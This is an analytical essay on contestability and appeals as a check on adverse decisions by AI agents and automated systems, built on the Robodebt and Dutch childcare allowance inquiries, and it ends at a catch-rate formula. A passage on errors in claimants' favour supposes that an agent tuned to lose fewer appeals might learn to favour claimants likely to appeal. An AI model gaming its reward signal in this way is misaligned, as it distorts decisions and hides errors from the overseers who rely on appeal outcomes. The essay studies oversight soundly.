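# Contestability and Appeal as Oversight of Consequential Decisions by AI Agents

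## Two automated debt schemes and what official inquiries found

Contestability is the practical ability of a person to challenge a decision about them and have it changed if it is wrong. In a hypothetical case from Australia in 2017, Centrelink, the government's benefits office, writes to a former student. The letter says that the tax office's figures for her income five years earlier do not match what she told Centrelink while she was on benefit, and that she may owe a debt unless she explains the difference by a set date. She reported correctly every fortnight, but to show this she needs payslips from an employer she left years ago. She can see at once that something is wrong, but the agency has not noticed because nobody there has looked at her file. These steps match the procedure that Justice Murphy (2021) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, when he approved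 the settlement of a class action over the scheme known as Robodebt. He noted that people often had great difficulty finding records that old.

Agencies and companies increasingly leave these adverse decisions to software. An adverse decision takes something from a person or refuses them something, for example by imposing a debt, stopping a payment or rejecting a claim. Under Australia's current rules for unemployed people, an IT system can itself start the suspension of a payment. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat for nearly forty years on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, reports in *Australian Social Services Scandals* (2026) that 194,670 of the 641,135 people under these rules had a payment suspended in a single quarter. An AI agent goes further than a program that calculates one sum, because it carries out a task through a series of actions with little or no human approval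 of each step. It might look up records, send letters or change an account. The deployer (the agency or company that uses the agent to decide about people) can have it handle every step from first suspicion of a debt to collection.

Two benefit schemes that went badly wrong, Robodebt and the Dutch childcare allowance, provide much of the best evidence on when an appeal by the person affected catches errors that every check before the decision missed. Official inquiries with powers to demand documents and question ministers and senior officials later investigated both schemes in detail.

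### How Robodebt produced debts

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on their income each fortnight. A recipient with irregular hours reports each fortnight's earnings to Centrelink, and the payment changes accordingly. The tax office has less detailed records, which show the total pay employers reported for a year or a period of employment.

Robodebt began with an automatic match between these records. The software divided the tax-office total evenly over the fortnights of the period, a step known as income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income by a deadline, normally through a website. If the person did not reply, or replied without enough payslips or bank statements, the software replaced the reported income with the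 averaged figure, recalculated the benefit and sent a debt notice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the system in 2017, explained that it filled any gaps in a person's information with averaged tax data, so a partial answer did not help much.

The department also presumed that the overpayment was the recipient's fault, and therefore added a 10 per cent "recovery fee". Justice Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, saw no justification for the fee in any circumstances. The department then took instalments out of current benefits, used private debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond, and intercepted tax refunds. It could also recover money from bank accounts.

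The method can produce a debt for someone who reported her income correctly. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then stops work and receives benefit for the other 13, in which she earns nothing and reports nothing. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The comparison therefore shows A$500 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefit, or A$6,500 in all. The size of the debt depends on the income test. Under a test simpler than the real one, which ignores the first A$100 a fortnight and takes away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above it, her supposed overpayment is A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. The fee brings the bill to A$2,860.

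Suppose a man also earned A$13,000, at A$500 in every fortnight of the year. He drew benefit in 13 of those fortnights and reported no income, so he really did conceal A$6,500. The tax office's annual figure is the same for him and the student, so no calculation from it can distinguish them. Only fortnightly records can, and the worker, the employer or the bank holds those.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but according to Carney, the department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients did. Peter Whiteford, a social-policy professor who analysed the data for the later Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He had warned about averaging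 in 2017. He told the ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that at the time he thought the department could not possibly have done it.

Data matching was already in use before 2015, but the step after the match changed. According to Kyrou, a match had previously only picked out files. A compliance officer then manually reviewed those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Robodebt removed this officer. The department stopped using its powers to get records from employers, and instead gave people an income figure and left them to disprove it.

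### Dates and scale

Officials drew up the plan in late 2014, and that December government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. A cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 as a budget measure. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes a pilot in 2015, wider use, a pause in January 2017 after heavy public criticism, and a restart later that year. The online platform dates from September 2016. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law, as members of the appeal tribunal had been ruling for years. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. Kyrou dates the end of the scheme to June 2020. It ran under at least four names, including Online Compliance Intervention, according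 to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Carney counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, worth A$1.75 billion, or roughly A$2,200 a debt. In the Federal Court, Murphy put the number of people lower, at about 433,000, and the debts at a similar total of at least A$1.76 billion, of which the government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, used the court's figures when he approved a further A$475 million in compensation. On either count, no compliance officer working through files could have made an error on this scale.

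Some people who received a letter did owe money. About 202,000 of the 648,000 class action members had debts that the department had calculated largely from their own payslips, bank statements and other information, and Murphy thought their legal claims weak. A Robodebt letter therefore did not prove that either the agency or the recipient had made a mistake. For those who owed nothing, the harm went well beyond money. Many told the court they were ashamed at being taken for welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after a demand for a debt that she said he did not owe.

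### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch scheme involved less arithmetic and more suspicion. Since 2005 the benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of registered childcare. Parents estimate their costs for the coming year and receive the money in advance. They must pay part of the bill themselves and be able to prove it with bank statements. In the early years the authority made few checks before paying. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report to the House of Representatives of the States General, traced this to an inadequate computer system, which left officials verifying claims afterwards, sometimes five years late. An honest parent could therefore spend the allowance on childcare and learn years later that the paperwork was incomplete.

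A better system arrived in 2011 with a risk model that learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, to pick out suspect applications. Staff then checked those applications by hand and could ask for more documents. In 2020 the national data protection authority found that the model was discriminatory.

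Political pressure rose sharply in 2013, when the press exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected housing and healthcare benefits through false addresses. The tax authority set up a special team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to pursue organisers of fraud, including childcare agencies. When officials suspected an agency, they also came to suspect all its customers. They stopped the allowance of whole groups of parents, sometimes without warning, before examining individual cases. Staff called this the "80/20" approach because they presumed that 80 per cent of the parents in such a group were in the wrong and 20 per cent in the right. The committee found no figures behind the ratio. In 2015 senior officials added the effect on the innocent 20 per cent to a list of action points, as a dilemma to raise with politicians, but the item stayed there for a long time and then disappeared. In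 the best-known case, CAF 11, the authority consulted investigators and prosecutors and concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

A separate rule, known as "all or nothing", determined the size of the demands. If officials found any error or inconsistency, such as a missing signature or a parental contribution paid only in part, they set the whole year's allowance to zero and reclaimed all of it. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and could prove all of her own contribution except €500. Under "all or nothing" she owed the full €10,000, whereas under an approach that tax officials themselves proposed in late 2014 she would have repaid only €500. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), written by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, mentions cases in which the authority reclaimed several years of allowances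 of around €30,000 a year. Because poorer families received larger allowances, they generally faced larger demands.

No statute expressly required this. In 2009 the government's legal adviser told the tax authority that it could reduce an allowance proportionally and should look at each case on its merits, though he thought the strict reading could also be argued. The authority chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. The cabinet ended the practice that December.

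A parent who could not pay at once could normally ask to repay in instalments they could afford. The authority refused this to anyone whose debt it attributed to malice or gross negligence. These parents had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, and officials could seize a car or force the sale of a home if they did not pay. Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 people were labelled this way. A random check later showed that 94 per cent of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes labels for which officials had no clear evidence, as well as those for which they had not properly recorded a reason or had never told the parent what it was, so it does not show that 94 per cent of these people were innocent. The distinction made little difference to a parent trying to dispute the label, since it is hard to answer an accusation without knowing its grounds.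 A memo from February 2016 proposed applying the label to everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee could not establish what became of the proposal.

### Mandates and conclusions of the inquiries

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had the widest brief. The government that took office in 2022 appointed Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, to investigate who set up the scheme and why; how officials handled risks, complaints and legal challenges; how they used debt collectors; and how the scheme affected people and public finances. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. On the day its report came out, Prime Minister Albanese issued a statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which quoted the commission's description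 of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Holmes's report also examines why the departments' lawyers, the appeal tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner did not or could not halt the scheme. In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of another department while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. In both cases, people whose job was to check the scheme worked from false or incomplete information. Affected people who had kept their payslips did not depend on the department's account in the same way.

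The Dutch committee of 2020 had a narrower task and less than six months. Parliament wanted to know what ministers and top officials had known about the hard line on fraud, what they had done about it, and why it had lasted so long. The committee's remit excluded blacklists and the use of nationality in risk profiles, so its report is a much better guide to the "all or nothing" rule than to the risk model. The committee nevertheless looked beyond ministers and concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that as a result parents "never had a chance". The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Venice Commission took most of its facts from this report, so its agreement on what happened is not independent confirmation.

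Parliament set up a second inquiry in 2022, into anti-fraud policy and public services as a whole, to establish how the affair had been possible. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly, "blind to people and the law"; House of Representatives of the States General, 2024), again blamed all three branches of government. Lawmakers had written rules so complicated that mistakes were likely, and had then allowed mistakes to be treated as fraud. Budget cuts, and savings targets that rewarded officials for finding fraud, made this worse. Under the heading "It could happen again tomorrow", the committee held that these patterns persist.

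Australia shared the Dutch preoccupation with fraud. A summary of the Royal Commission's report released by DFAT, the foreign affairs department, records that the evidence Holmes heard showed welfare fraud to be minuscule, despite what ministers had said over the years. In both countries, officials assumed that a discrepancy probably meant cheating. A person who appeals then has to overcome that presumption as well as show the error.

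All three inquiries examined schemes that had already failed in public. They provide strong evidence of how checks break down, because investigators could follow a warning from one person to the next and see where it stopped. They offer little evidence of how often ordinary appeals correct errors in better-run systems, which is a question for statistics.

### What rule-based systems can tell us about AI agents

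Neither scheme used anything like a modern AI agent. Robodebt was a fixed procedure built around a division and a subtraction. The Dutch risk model learned from data, and the Venice Commission calls it artificial intelligence, but it selected files for people to check. The ruinous Dutch demands came from a rule that officials had chosen and applied to everyone. So the two cases cannot show what kinds of mistakes an agent built on a language model will make, or how many.

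Robodebt already combined the steps that a deployer might now give to an AI agent: looking up a record, comparing it with another, writing to the person, waiting for a reply, judging whether the reply is good enough, raising the debt and starting collection. Once the department had joined these steps, no official had to ask whether the debt was plausible, and the person who received the letter was often the first human to consider the case. That would be just as true if the software were far more capable than Robodebt's. A better program might well have noticed that students have irregular incomes, but it still could not have learned a student's fortnightly pay from an annual total.

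AI agents may be harder to correct in one respect. Averaging was an error in the rule itself, so it recurred in every case where the rule was applied, and one person who exposed it had in principle exposed it for everybody. An AI agent may treat two similar files differently, in which case a successful appeal in one is weaker evidence of what went wrong in others.

Plain software still causes trouble. The Australian suspensions mentioned at the start come from the Targeted Compliance Framework. Parliament had changed the law so that certain penalties were no longer mandatory but decided case by case. According to Carney, the ombudsman found in August 2025 that nobody had programmed this change into the system. Deloitte, which the government had asked for assurance about the framework, could not confirm that any aspect of it complied with the law.

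The Royal Commission recommended that wherever government automates decisions, the people affected should have a clear path to a review, departments should explain in plain language on their websites how the process works, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, for both their technical workings and their fairness to those people.

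## What contestability means, and how it differs from explanation, complaint and redress

Of the safeguards that the Royal Commission recommended for automated decisions, only a clear path to review lets an affected person get a decision changed. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between such safeguards. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) treats redress, remedy, recourse and contestability as one concept, since all of them aim to help people undo unfair outcomes. This does little harm in a survey of the obstacles people meet, but more in a promise to the public, because a deployer can then provide most of the safeguards and leave out the review that would have reversed the error.

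### One refused claim

Suppose a city pays rent support to tenants who earn less than €2,000 a month, and an AI agent handles the claims. It looks up a tenant's pay, finds €2,150 and refuses her claim. She earns €1,900, but the payroll file still lists a €250-a-month weekend job that she gave up in the spring.

The agent's letter says that the tenant's income is €2,150 and the limit is €2,000. This adequately explains the decision, but the decision is wrong. According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), an explanation covers why the organisation decided as it did, and the organisation chooses what to include. Contestation concerns whether the decision was correct, and the affected person directs the inquiry. The tenant needs to see what makes up the €2,150, and then she needs someone with the power to change the decision.

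Computer scientists have worked more on recourse, meaning what a person could change to get a different result next time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) says a refused applicant should learn why the system refused and what to do to succeed in future. The tenant would learn that she needs to earn at least €151 a month less. If she cut her hours, she would give up wages to get support she was already entitled to. Recourse goes wrong here because it assumes the decision was valid, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. It also usually takes the target as fixed, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), so nobody questions the income limit either.

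If the city took four months to reply, or wrote in a language she cannot read, she can complain about how it treated her. The city can accept the complaint and apologise without reversing the refusal.

An audit is an examination of the system by someone it does not affect. An auditor might discover that 4 per cent of refusals rest on stale payroll data without seeing this tenant's case. Upfront review covers every check made before a decision takes effect, including human approval. Such approval might have prevented the refusal, but an official who sees the same €2,150 on the screen will probably approve it. The tenant cannot start either check herself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, likewise argue that neither an audit nor a nominal human in the loop gives job applicants anything they can invoke.

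Redress comes after a successful challenge. For the tenant, it would mean payment of the missing months of support, compensation if she fell behind with the rent, and a corrected payroll record. Pi and Proctor also list guarantees that the wrong will not happen again as a form of redress. A person can win a challenge and get no redress, as in Stewart's example of a credit bureau that admits a mistake but does not correct the record. He counts this as the last of five ways contestation fails. In the other four, people get no reason, get a reason they cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, or reach a reviewer who works to no clear standard.

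### Four things a person can contest

The tenant's quarrel is with a fact on file. Other claimants might have quite different grounds, and the remedy changes with them.

| What the person contests | Example | What would put it right | Who else has the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | The payroll file lists a job she has left | Correct the record and decide again | Perhaps nobody, unless the whole file is stale |
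| The application of the rule | The agent counts a one-off tax refund as monthly pay, though the rule excludes refunds | Decide again under the rule as written | Claimants whose refunds the agent misread |
| The rule | The city counts pay before child maintenance, though the law counts what is left after it | Change the rule and reopen the claims it affected | Every claimant who pays maintenance |
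| The use of an automated system | The city had no authority to let software refuse claims | Have an official decide | Everyone the system refused |

In computing, the right to challenge data came first. The slides in Columbia University's *contestability and law* trace it to an American advisory committee convened in 1972, which wanted people to be able to correct inaccurate computer records. Later proposals extended beyond data. In April and May 2019, the Australian government consulted on AI ethics principles, one of which would let people challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on the subject. Many submitters wanted the principle to cover a system's design as well, including its training data and decision rules. Several also doubted that individuals could use such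 a right, because they cannot see inside the system and may not notice discrimination from a single case. Some therefore proposed class actions, or letting other bodies bring a challenge on someone's behalf.

Where no procedure exists, people may contest the use of a system by other means. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades for students who could not sit exams during the pandemic. According to Pursuit (2021), the University of Melbourne's research magazine, students had no process for appealing their grades. After they protested, the algorithm's grade counted only where it was higher than the teachers' assessment.

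When an AI agent makes a decision, it can be hard to tell whether an error comes from the rule or from how the agent applied it. Robodebt's rule was a formula that anyone with access to the code could read. An agent built on a language model may work from a written policy and an instruction such as "treat regular payments as income". If it counts a monthly gift from a tenant's grandmother as income, the fault could lie in the agent's reading or in the city's wording. The tenant should not have to show which it was before anyone will look at her case.

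### Attempts at a formal definition

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest recent definition, under which a system is contestable if affected people can challenge and influence either a particular outcome or the way the system decides in future. It also proposes a measure that combines whether people can act on the explanations they get, whether a challenge can succeed at all, and the success rate of whoever fares worst. Including that success rate is sensible, since an appeal that only lawyers can win is not much use to most people. But the rate also goes up when a deployer makes more mistakes that are obvious and reverses them on request.

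Freiesleben and colleagues define something narrower, the grounds for reversing a single decision. Their deployer wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. It approves her if the probability of repayment is above a threshold $\tau$, say 80 per cent. There are then three decisions to compare:

- the decision that fits what she would really do, $d^* = y$, where $y$ is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not;
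- the decision that her true circumstances $x$ justify, $d(x)$, which is 1 if the true probability $p(x)$ exceeds $\tau$;
- the decision the bank actually makes, $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$, which is 1 if the model's estimate $\hat{p}(\tilde{x})$, calculated from the facts on file $\tilde{x}$, exceeds $\tau$.

They call the actual decision normatively contestable if it differs from $d^*$ and epistemically contestable if it differs from $d(x)$. Suppose the model estimates a 74 per cent chance that the applicant will repay, and the bank refuses her. If her true circumstances justify 85 per cent, the bank has broken its own standard and she may be able to prove it. If they justify 74 per cent but she would have repaid, the refusal is still a mistake, but nobody can show that when the decision is made.

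The paper identifies three types of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that a fact was wrong. If the applicant proves that her file contains an error, and the model gives a different answer once the error is corrected, the bank can keep its refusal only by doubting its own model. The tenant with the weekend job has this kind of evidence.

Another type is evidence the system never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it gets additional facts, which is a good reason to let people submit them. In practice, the deployer usually has no model that takes drafts as input, so the student has to persuade a person that the drafts matter.

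The third type is predictive multiplicity. Training could usually have produced many models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. At least 30 of the models are wrong, whether or not her circumstances justify approval, so the bank needs a reason to think its own model is not one of them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that gave different answers when someone ran it repeatedly on one file. Such a split is a reason to doubt the refusal, but the refusal may still be right.

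*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes information that is enough to trigger a review from information that is enough to overturn the decision. It defines contestability by the lower standard, as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Disagreement between models seems to meet the lower standard easily but the higher one only sometimes.

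### How far counterfactual explanations help

Much of the hope for contestability has rested on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have led to a different result, as in "with €2,000 more income you would have qualified". They are easy to produce and understand. But for any refusal, many such explanations are true at once, and which one is useful depends on what went wrong.

Counterfactual explanations work best against discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be all a rejected applicant needs to contest the decision. But a model might treat white women and black men properly and still favour white men, so someone has to test combinations of characteristics too. With ten suspect characteristics, each either changed or left alone, there are 1,023 combinations to rule out. A deployer that chooses which counterfactual to send can choose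 a harmless one, such as "if you had had a PhD".

Counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She will discover the error only if the counterfactual she receives happens to mention that ratio. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

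Freiesleben and colleagues prove a similar result. If a bank refuses one applicant and would approve an almost identical one, one of the two decisions looks wrong, but it could be the approval. Counterfactual explanations, and two other common kinds that the paper examines, can therefore show at most that the model errs somewhere near the applicant's case.

Stewart, Freiesleben and colleagues, and Huang and Grote all recommend letting people put their own "what if" questions to the system. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions, because enough answers would allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private data. They would also provide case workers to help people choose which questions to ask. This costs more than an automatic sentence in a letter, and being able to use such a sentence was much of the appeal of counterfactuals.

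### When the software is right and the rule is unlawful

Suppose a tenant really does earn €2,150 a month but pays €300 of it in child maintenance. The law counts income after maintenance, so her income is €1,850 and she is entitled to support. The city, however, told the agent to use pay before maintenance. The payroll record is correct, and the agent follows its instructions exactly and would give the same answer every time. Pursuit raises the general question of what grounds anyone has to contest a result when the algorithm did what it was programmed to do.

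Under Freiesleben and colleagues' definition, she may have no grounds to contest the decision. They measure decisions against the deployer's own principles and explicitly set aside challenges to those principles. If the city's principle is "pay below €2,000", there is no wrong fact and no disagreement between models, and her maintenance receipts are irrelevant.

The definition can be fixed by measuring a public agency's decisions against the law that binds the agency instead of the policy it adopted. Her receipts then become evidence the system was wrong to ignore. Provided the system has a field for maintenance, a "what if" question might even expose the fault, because changing the payment to zero would not change the answer.

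Her case poses a different problem for Huang and Grote's account. They separate challenges to a single decision from the question of whether a system is fit to use on everybody, which they leave largely to experts and authorities. The tenant is contesting one refusal, but her objection applies to every claimant who pays maintenance. Moreira and colleagues' wider definition covers both, since a successful challenge can change the decision or the system.

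The Dutch "all or nothing" rule put parents in much the same position. A parent who had left €500 of her own contribution unpaid could not dispute the figure. She needed a reviewer to rule that the law allowed a smaller demand, which the highest administrative court refused to do for years. Robodebt's income averaging was different, because someone with old payslips could successfully challenge the data, even as the unlawful method continued for everyone else. Internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it, may be enough to correct an outdated payroll record, but it is of little use against a rule that the reviewing staff must apply.

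### Two reasons for allowing appeals

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes two values in contestation. It corrects errors, and it respects the dignity of the person the decision is about. A challenge to one decision can also uncover systemic errors, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) makes a version of the dignity argument, that people can reject the authority of a system that performs well if they cannot question its decisions and get "a credible second look".

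To find out which reason matters to the people concerned, Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether they offered features such as an appeal to a human or an independent audit for bias. An appeal made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and an audit about 7. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent made them about 28 points more likely to choose it.

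People valued an appeal almost the same whether the system erred more or less often. If they wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued one more when errors were more common. The result fits the idea that people also want to be heard, but there are other possible explanations. The choices were hypothetical, the appeal cost nothing, and the description did not mention how well it worked. Applicants may have assumed that a company that rejects 30 per cent of good candidates would handle appeals badly too.

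The two reasons, correcting errors and showing respect, lead to different designs. Suppose the city refuses 20,000 claims a year and can carry out 1,000 human reviews. To correct the most errors, it should review the refusals most likely to be wrong, whether or not anyone has appealed, and skip hopeless appeals. To show respect, it should hear the people who ask for a review, including those who will lose.

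They also differ on who should review decisions. If a second AI system finds more errors than an official, the case for accuracy favours using the AI. One of the Australian submissions Lyons and colleagues read claimed a right to a final decision by a person, while National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers could introduce bias and inconsistency. A similar choice arises when a system people can understand is less accurate than one they can't understand.

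Once the city has listened to the tenant's appeal, corrected her record and paid her, it has treated her with respect. Someone concerned with errors would also want it to search the payroll file for other entries for jobs that people have left. Looking for similar errors often achieves less when human officials make the decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when one adjudicator among thousands has a peculiar bias, reversing one of that person's decisions does little for the system as a whole. But a fault in shared data or software can affect thousands of claims, and the city can correct all of them.

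Respect is also easier to fake. Wang and colleagues cite Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), who found that people judged a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to change the decision. A deployer that measured only satisfaction could therefore run a courteous appeal that never corrected anything. Detecting this would require measuring the catch rate, the share of all wrong decisions that appeals correct.

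## Why an appeal can catch errors that review before launch misses

Appeals are a useful check on errors only if they find some that review before launch misses. The argument that they do is that some errors depend on facts only the affected person has, and that person has a reason to speak up. A reviewer new to the case also doesn't share the assumptions of the system's designers, and real cases combine circumstances that nobody thought to test together. These premises are all true to some extent. But Robodebt and the Dutch childcare allowance support the argument less well than one might expect, because in both cases government lawyers had raised the central problem years before the schemes ended.

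### Facts that only the affected person has

In November 2014, officials at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, tested averaging on past cases. It produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of the cases from 2010–11, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. But officials could not use averaging to tell honest reports from false ones, so the test could not show how many of these overpayments were real.

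A recipient who still has her payslips can tell whether her debt is real. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, AUSPUBLAW, 2018) reports that debts of thousands of dollars disappeared or shrank to a few hundred once someone worked out the actual earnings.

The agency could have found this out itself by asking employers, as it used to, but it was short of staff. It received matches for about 260,000 people for 2013–14 and had the resources for about 30,000 full reviews a year, so checking everyone would have taken almost nine times its annual capacity. Appeals let an agency choose which of the remaining files to review with little extra work, because they identify the ones where somebody disputes the figure. This fails if the agency treats silence as agreement, as Robodebt did.

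Better data will leave fewer facts that only the affected person knows. An AI agent with access to monthly payroll records could answer many of the questions Centrelink asked recipients. But the records can be wrong, as the payroll file was for the tenant who had given up her weekend job, and the agent may have nothing to check them against.

### A reason to speak up

An official who approves a wrong debt of A$2,860 usually loses nothing, while the student who receives the bill has good reason to check it. But her incentive depends on the amount. Suppose an appeal takes a day in which a claimant could have earned €120, and people with a good case win 70 per cent of the time. In purely financial terms, an appeal is then worthwhile only if more than about €170 is at stake. Smaller errors can continue for years, even if they add up to a large sum across all claimants.

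People have no such reason to report an error in their own favour. From 2004 to 2020, Centrelink misallocated earnings when a pay fortnight overlapped two benefit periods, which could leave people with slightly too much or too little. Carney describes the mistake as unintentional and undetected. Neither upfront review nor sixteen years of appeals revealed it.

A deployer that learned about errors only from appeals would therefore miss those in claimants' favour. If its agent made 1,000 errors of €500 against claimants and 1,000 in their favour, appeals could at best fix the underpayments, and the deployer would go on overpaying €500,000 without knowing it. If it then adjusted the agent to lose fewer appeals, the agent might learn to favour people who seemed likely to appeal. To find errors in claimants' favour, someone has to audit decisions whether or not anyone has complained. Claimants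 have an interest in this too, because they can be asked to repay an overpayment years later.

### A reviewer who did not design the system

Robodebt's designers made recipients responsible for missing payslips. When Carney heard an appeal as a tribunal member in March 2017, he asked instead whether the department had proved that a debt existed. He decided that averaged tax data could not prove one. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), he directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records.

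Other tribunal members, just as new to their cases, reached the opposite view. Kyrou counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that those 114 decisions had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful. So a fresh reviewer may still accept the agency's method without question, particularly if the person appealing disputes only the figures. The Dutch record is worse. Some parents won at first instance, according to the Venice Commission, but the tax authority appealed and the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" approach.

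A department can ask outsiders to review its plans before launch, and they may well disagree with the designers, but they can only object. On appeal, a tribunal has to decide whether a particular person owes the money, and its decision binds the agency at least in that person's case.

### Cases that no test covered

The overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes several faults in Robodebt's online system when it went into full operation in September 2016. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, counted some earnings twice because it failed to match employers' names, and mishandled certain allowances. These faults are poor evidence that testing has limits, because the department had done so little testing. It had not properly evaluated its pilot, and it had put off user testing of the screens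 until 2017.

Even a careful tester can miss a fault that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances. Suppose a fault affects one case in 5,000, perhaps when someone changed their surname and their employer in the same month. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen files has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. Over 500,000 real decisions, the fault will affect about 100 people. If each of them has a 5 per cent chance of appealing, and each appeal has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one appeal succeeds is 97 per cent.

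More testing would close much of this gap. Testing 20,000 files would cut the chance of missing the fault to about 2 per cent, and an AI system can easily generate that many invented cases. But somebody has to know the right answer to each of them, or the test will reproduce the designers' mistakes. Appeals have a more serious drawback, because a fault has to harm people before anyone can appeal. Testing is therefore a much better way to find the errors it can detect.

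### The warnings that officials did not follow

Review before launch did find Robodebt's main flaw, so none of these premises explains why the scheme went ahead. On 7 November 2014, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, replied to a colleague who had asked for advice a week earlier. He said that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that the resulting debts could be wrong. He could not see how anyone would defend them before a tribunal or court, especially when the government could ask employers for the real figures. He added that the department could not let such debts reach a tribunal, and that the plan might discourage people from appealing. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also quotes the lawyers' formal advice of 18 December, in which they warned in a single sentence that a debt calculated this way "may not be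 derived consistently with the legislative framework".

By then, officials at Social Services had decided to drop the idea. One later recalled finding it laughable, and another said it had made him want to swear, but nobody told the Department of Human Services before Christmas. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the plan would need a change in the law, but the following month officials left averaging out of the cabinet paper and wrote that no legislation was necessary.

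The Dutch warnings were less clear-cut. Before parliament passed the law on allowances in 2005, the advisory division of the Council of State warned against adopting it without a hardship clause, which would have let officials soften the rules in harsh cases. The Council for the Judiciary pointed out that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. Parliament adopted a hardship clause that covered only the effects of the assets test, and the Venice Commission calls that clause impractical. The 2009 legal advice allowed proportional reductions but also left room for the strict reading, so the tax authority did not defy its lawyer as plainly as the Australian departments defied theirs.

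Appeals in these two schemes could therefore reveal little about the central legal question that advisers had not already pointed out. But they could bring the same objection before somebody outside the department, on behalf of a person who stood to lose money, and do so again with every new case. Several hundred rulings are harder to ignore than a single memo, although the Australian departments ignored the rulings too.

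The existence of appeals may even have made it easier to launch Robodebt. An official at Human Services told the Royal Commission that when her colleagues talked with the department's lawyers in 2014, the consensus was that the risk of inaccurate debts already existed and that internal review and appeals dealt with it effectively. That December, the department's analysis of 866,857 records showed that averaging increased debts by about 13 per cent. To rely on appeals, officials needed some idea of how many people with a wrong debt would appeal and win.

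### Correcting one decision and exposing a systemic error

The catch rate puts a number on this. For a person who has received a wrong decision, three things have to happen before an appeal corrects it:

$$\text{catch rate} = P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{appeal} \mid \text{notice}) \times P(\text{correction} \mid \text{appeal})$$

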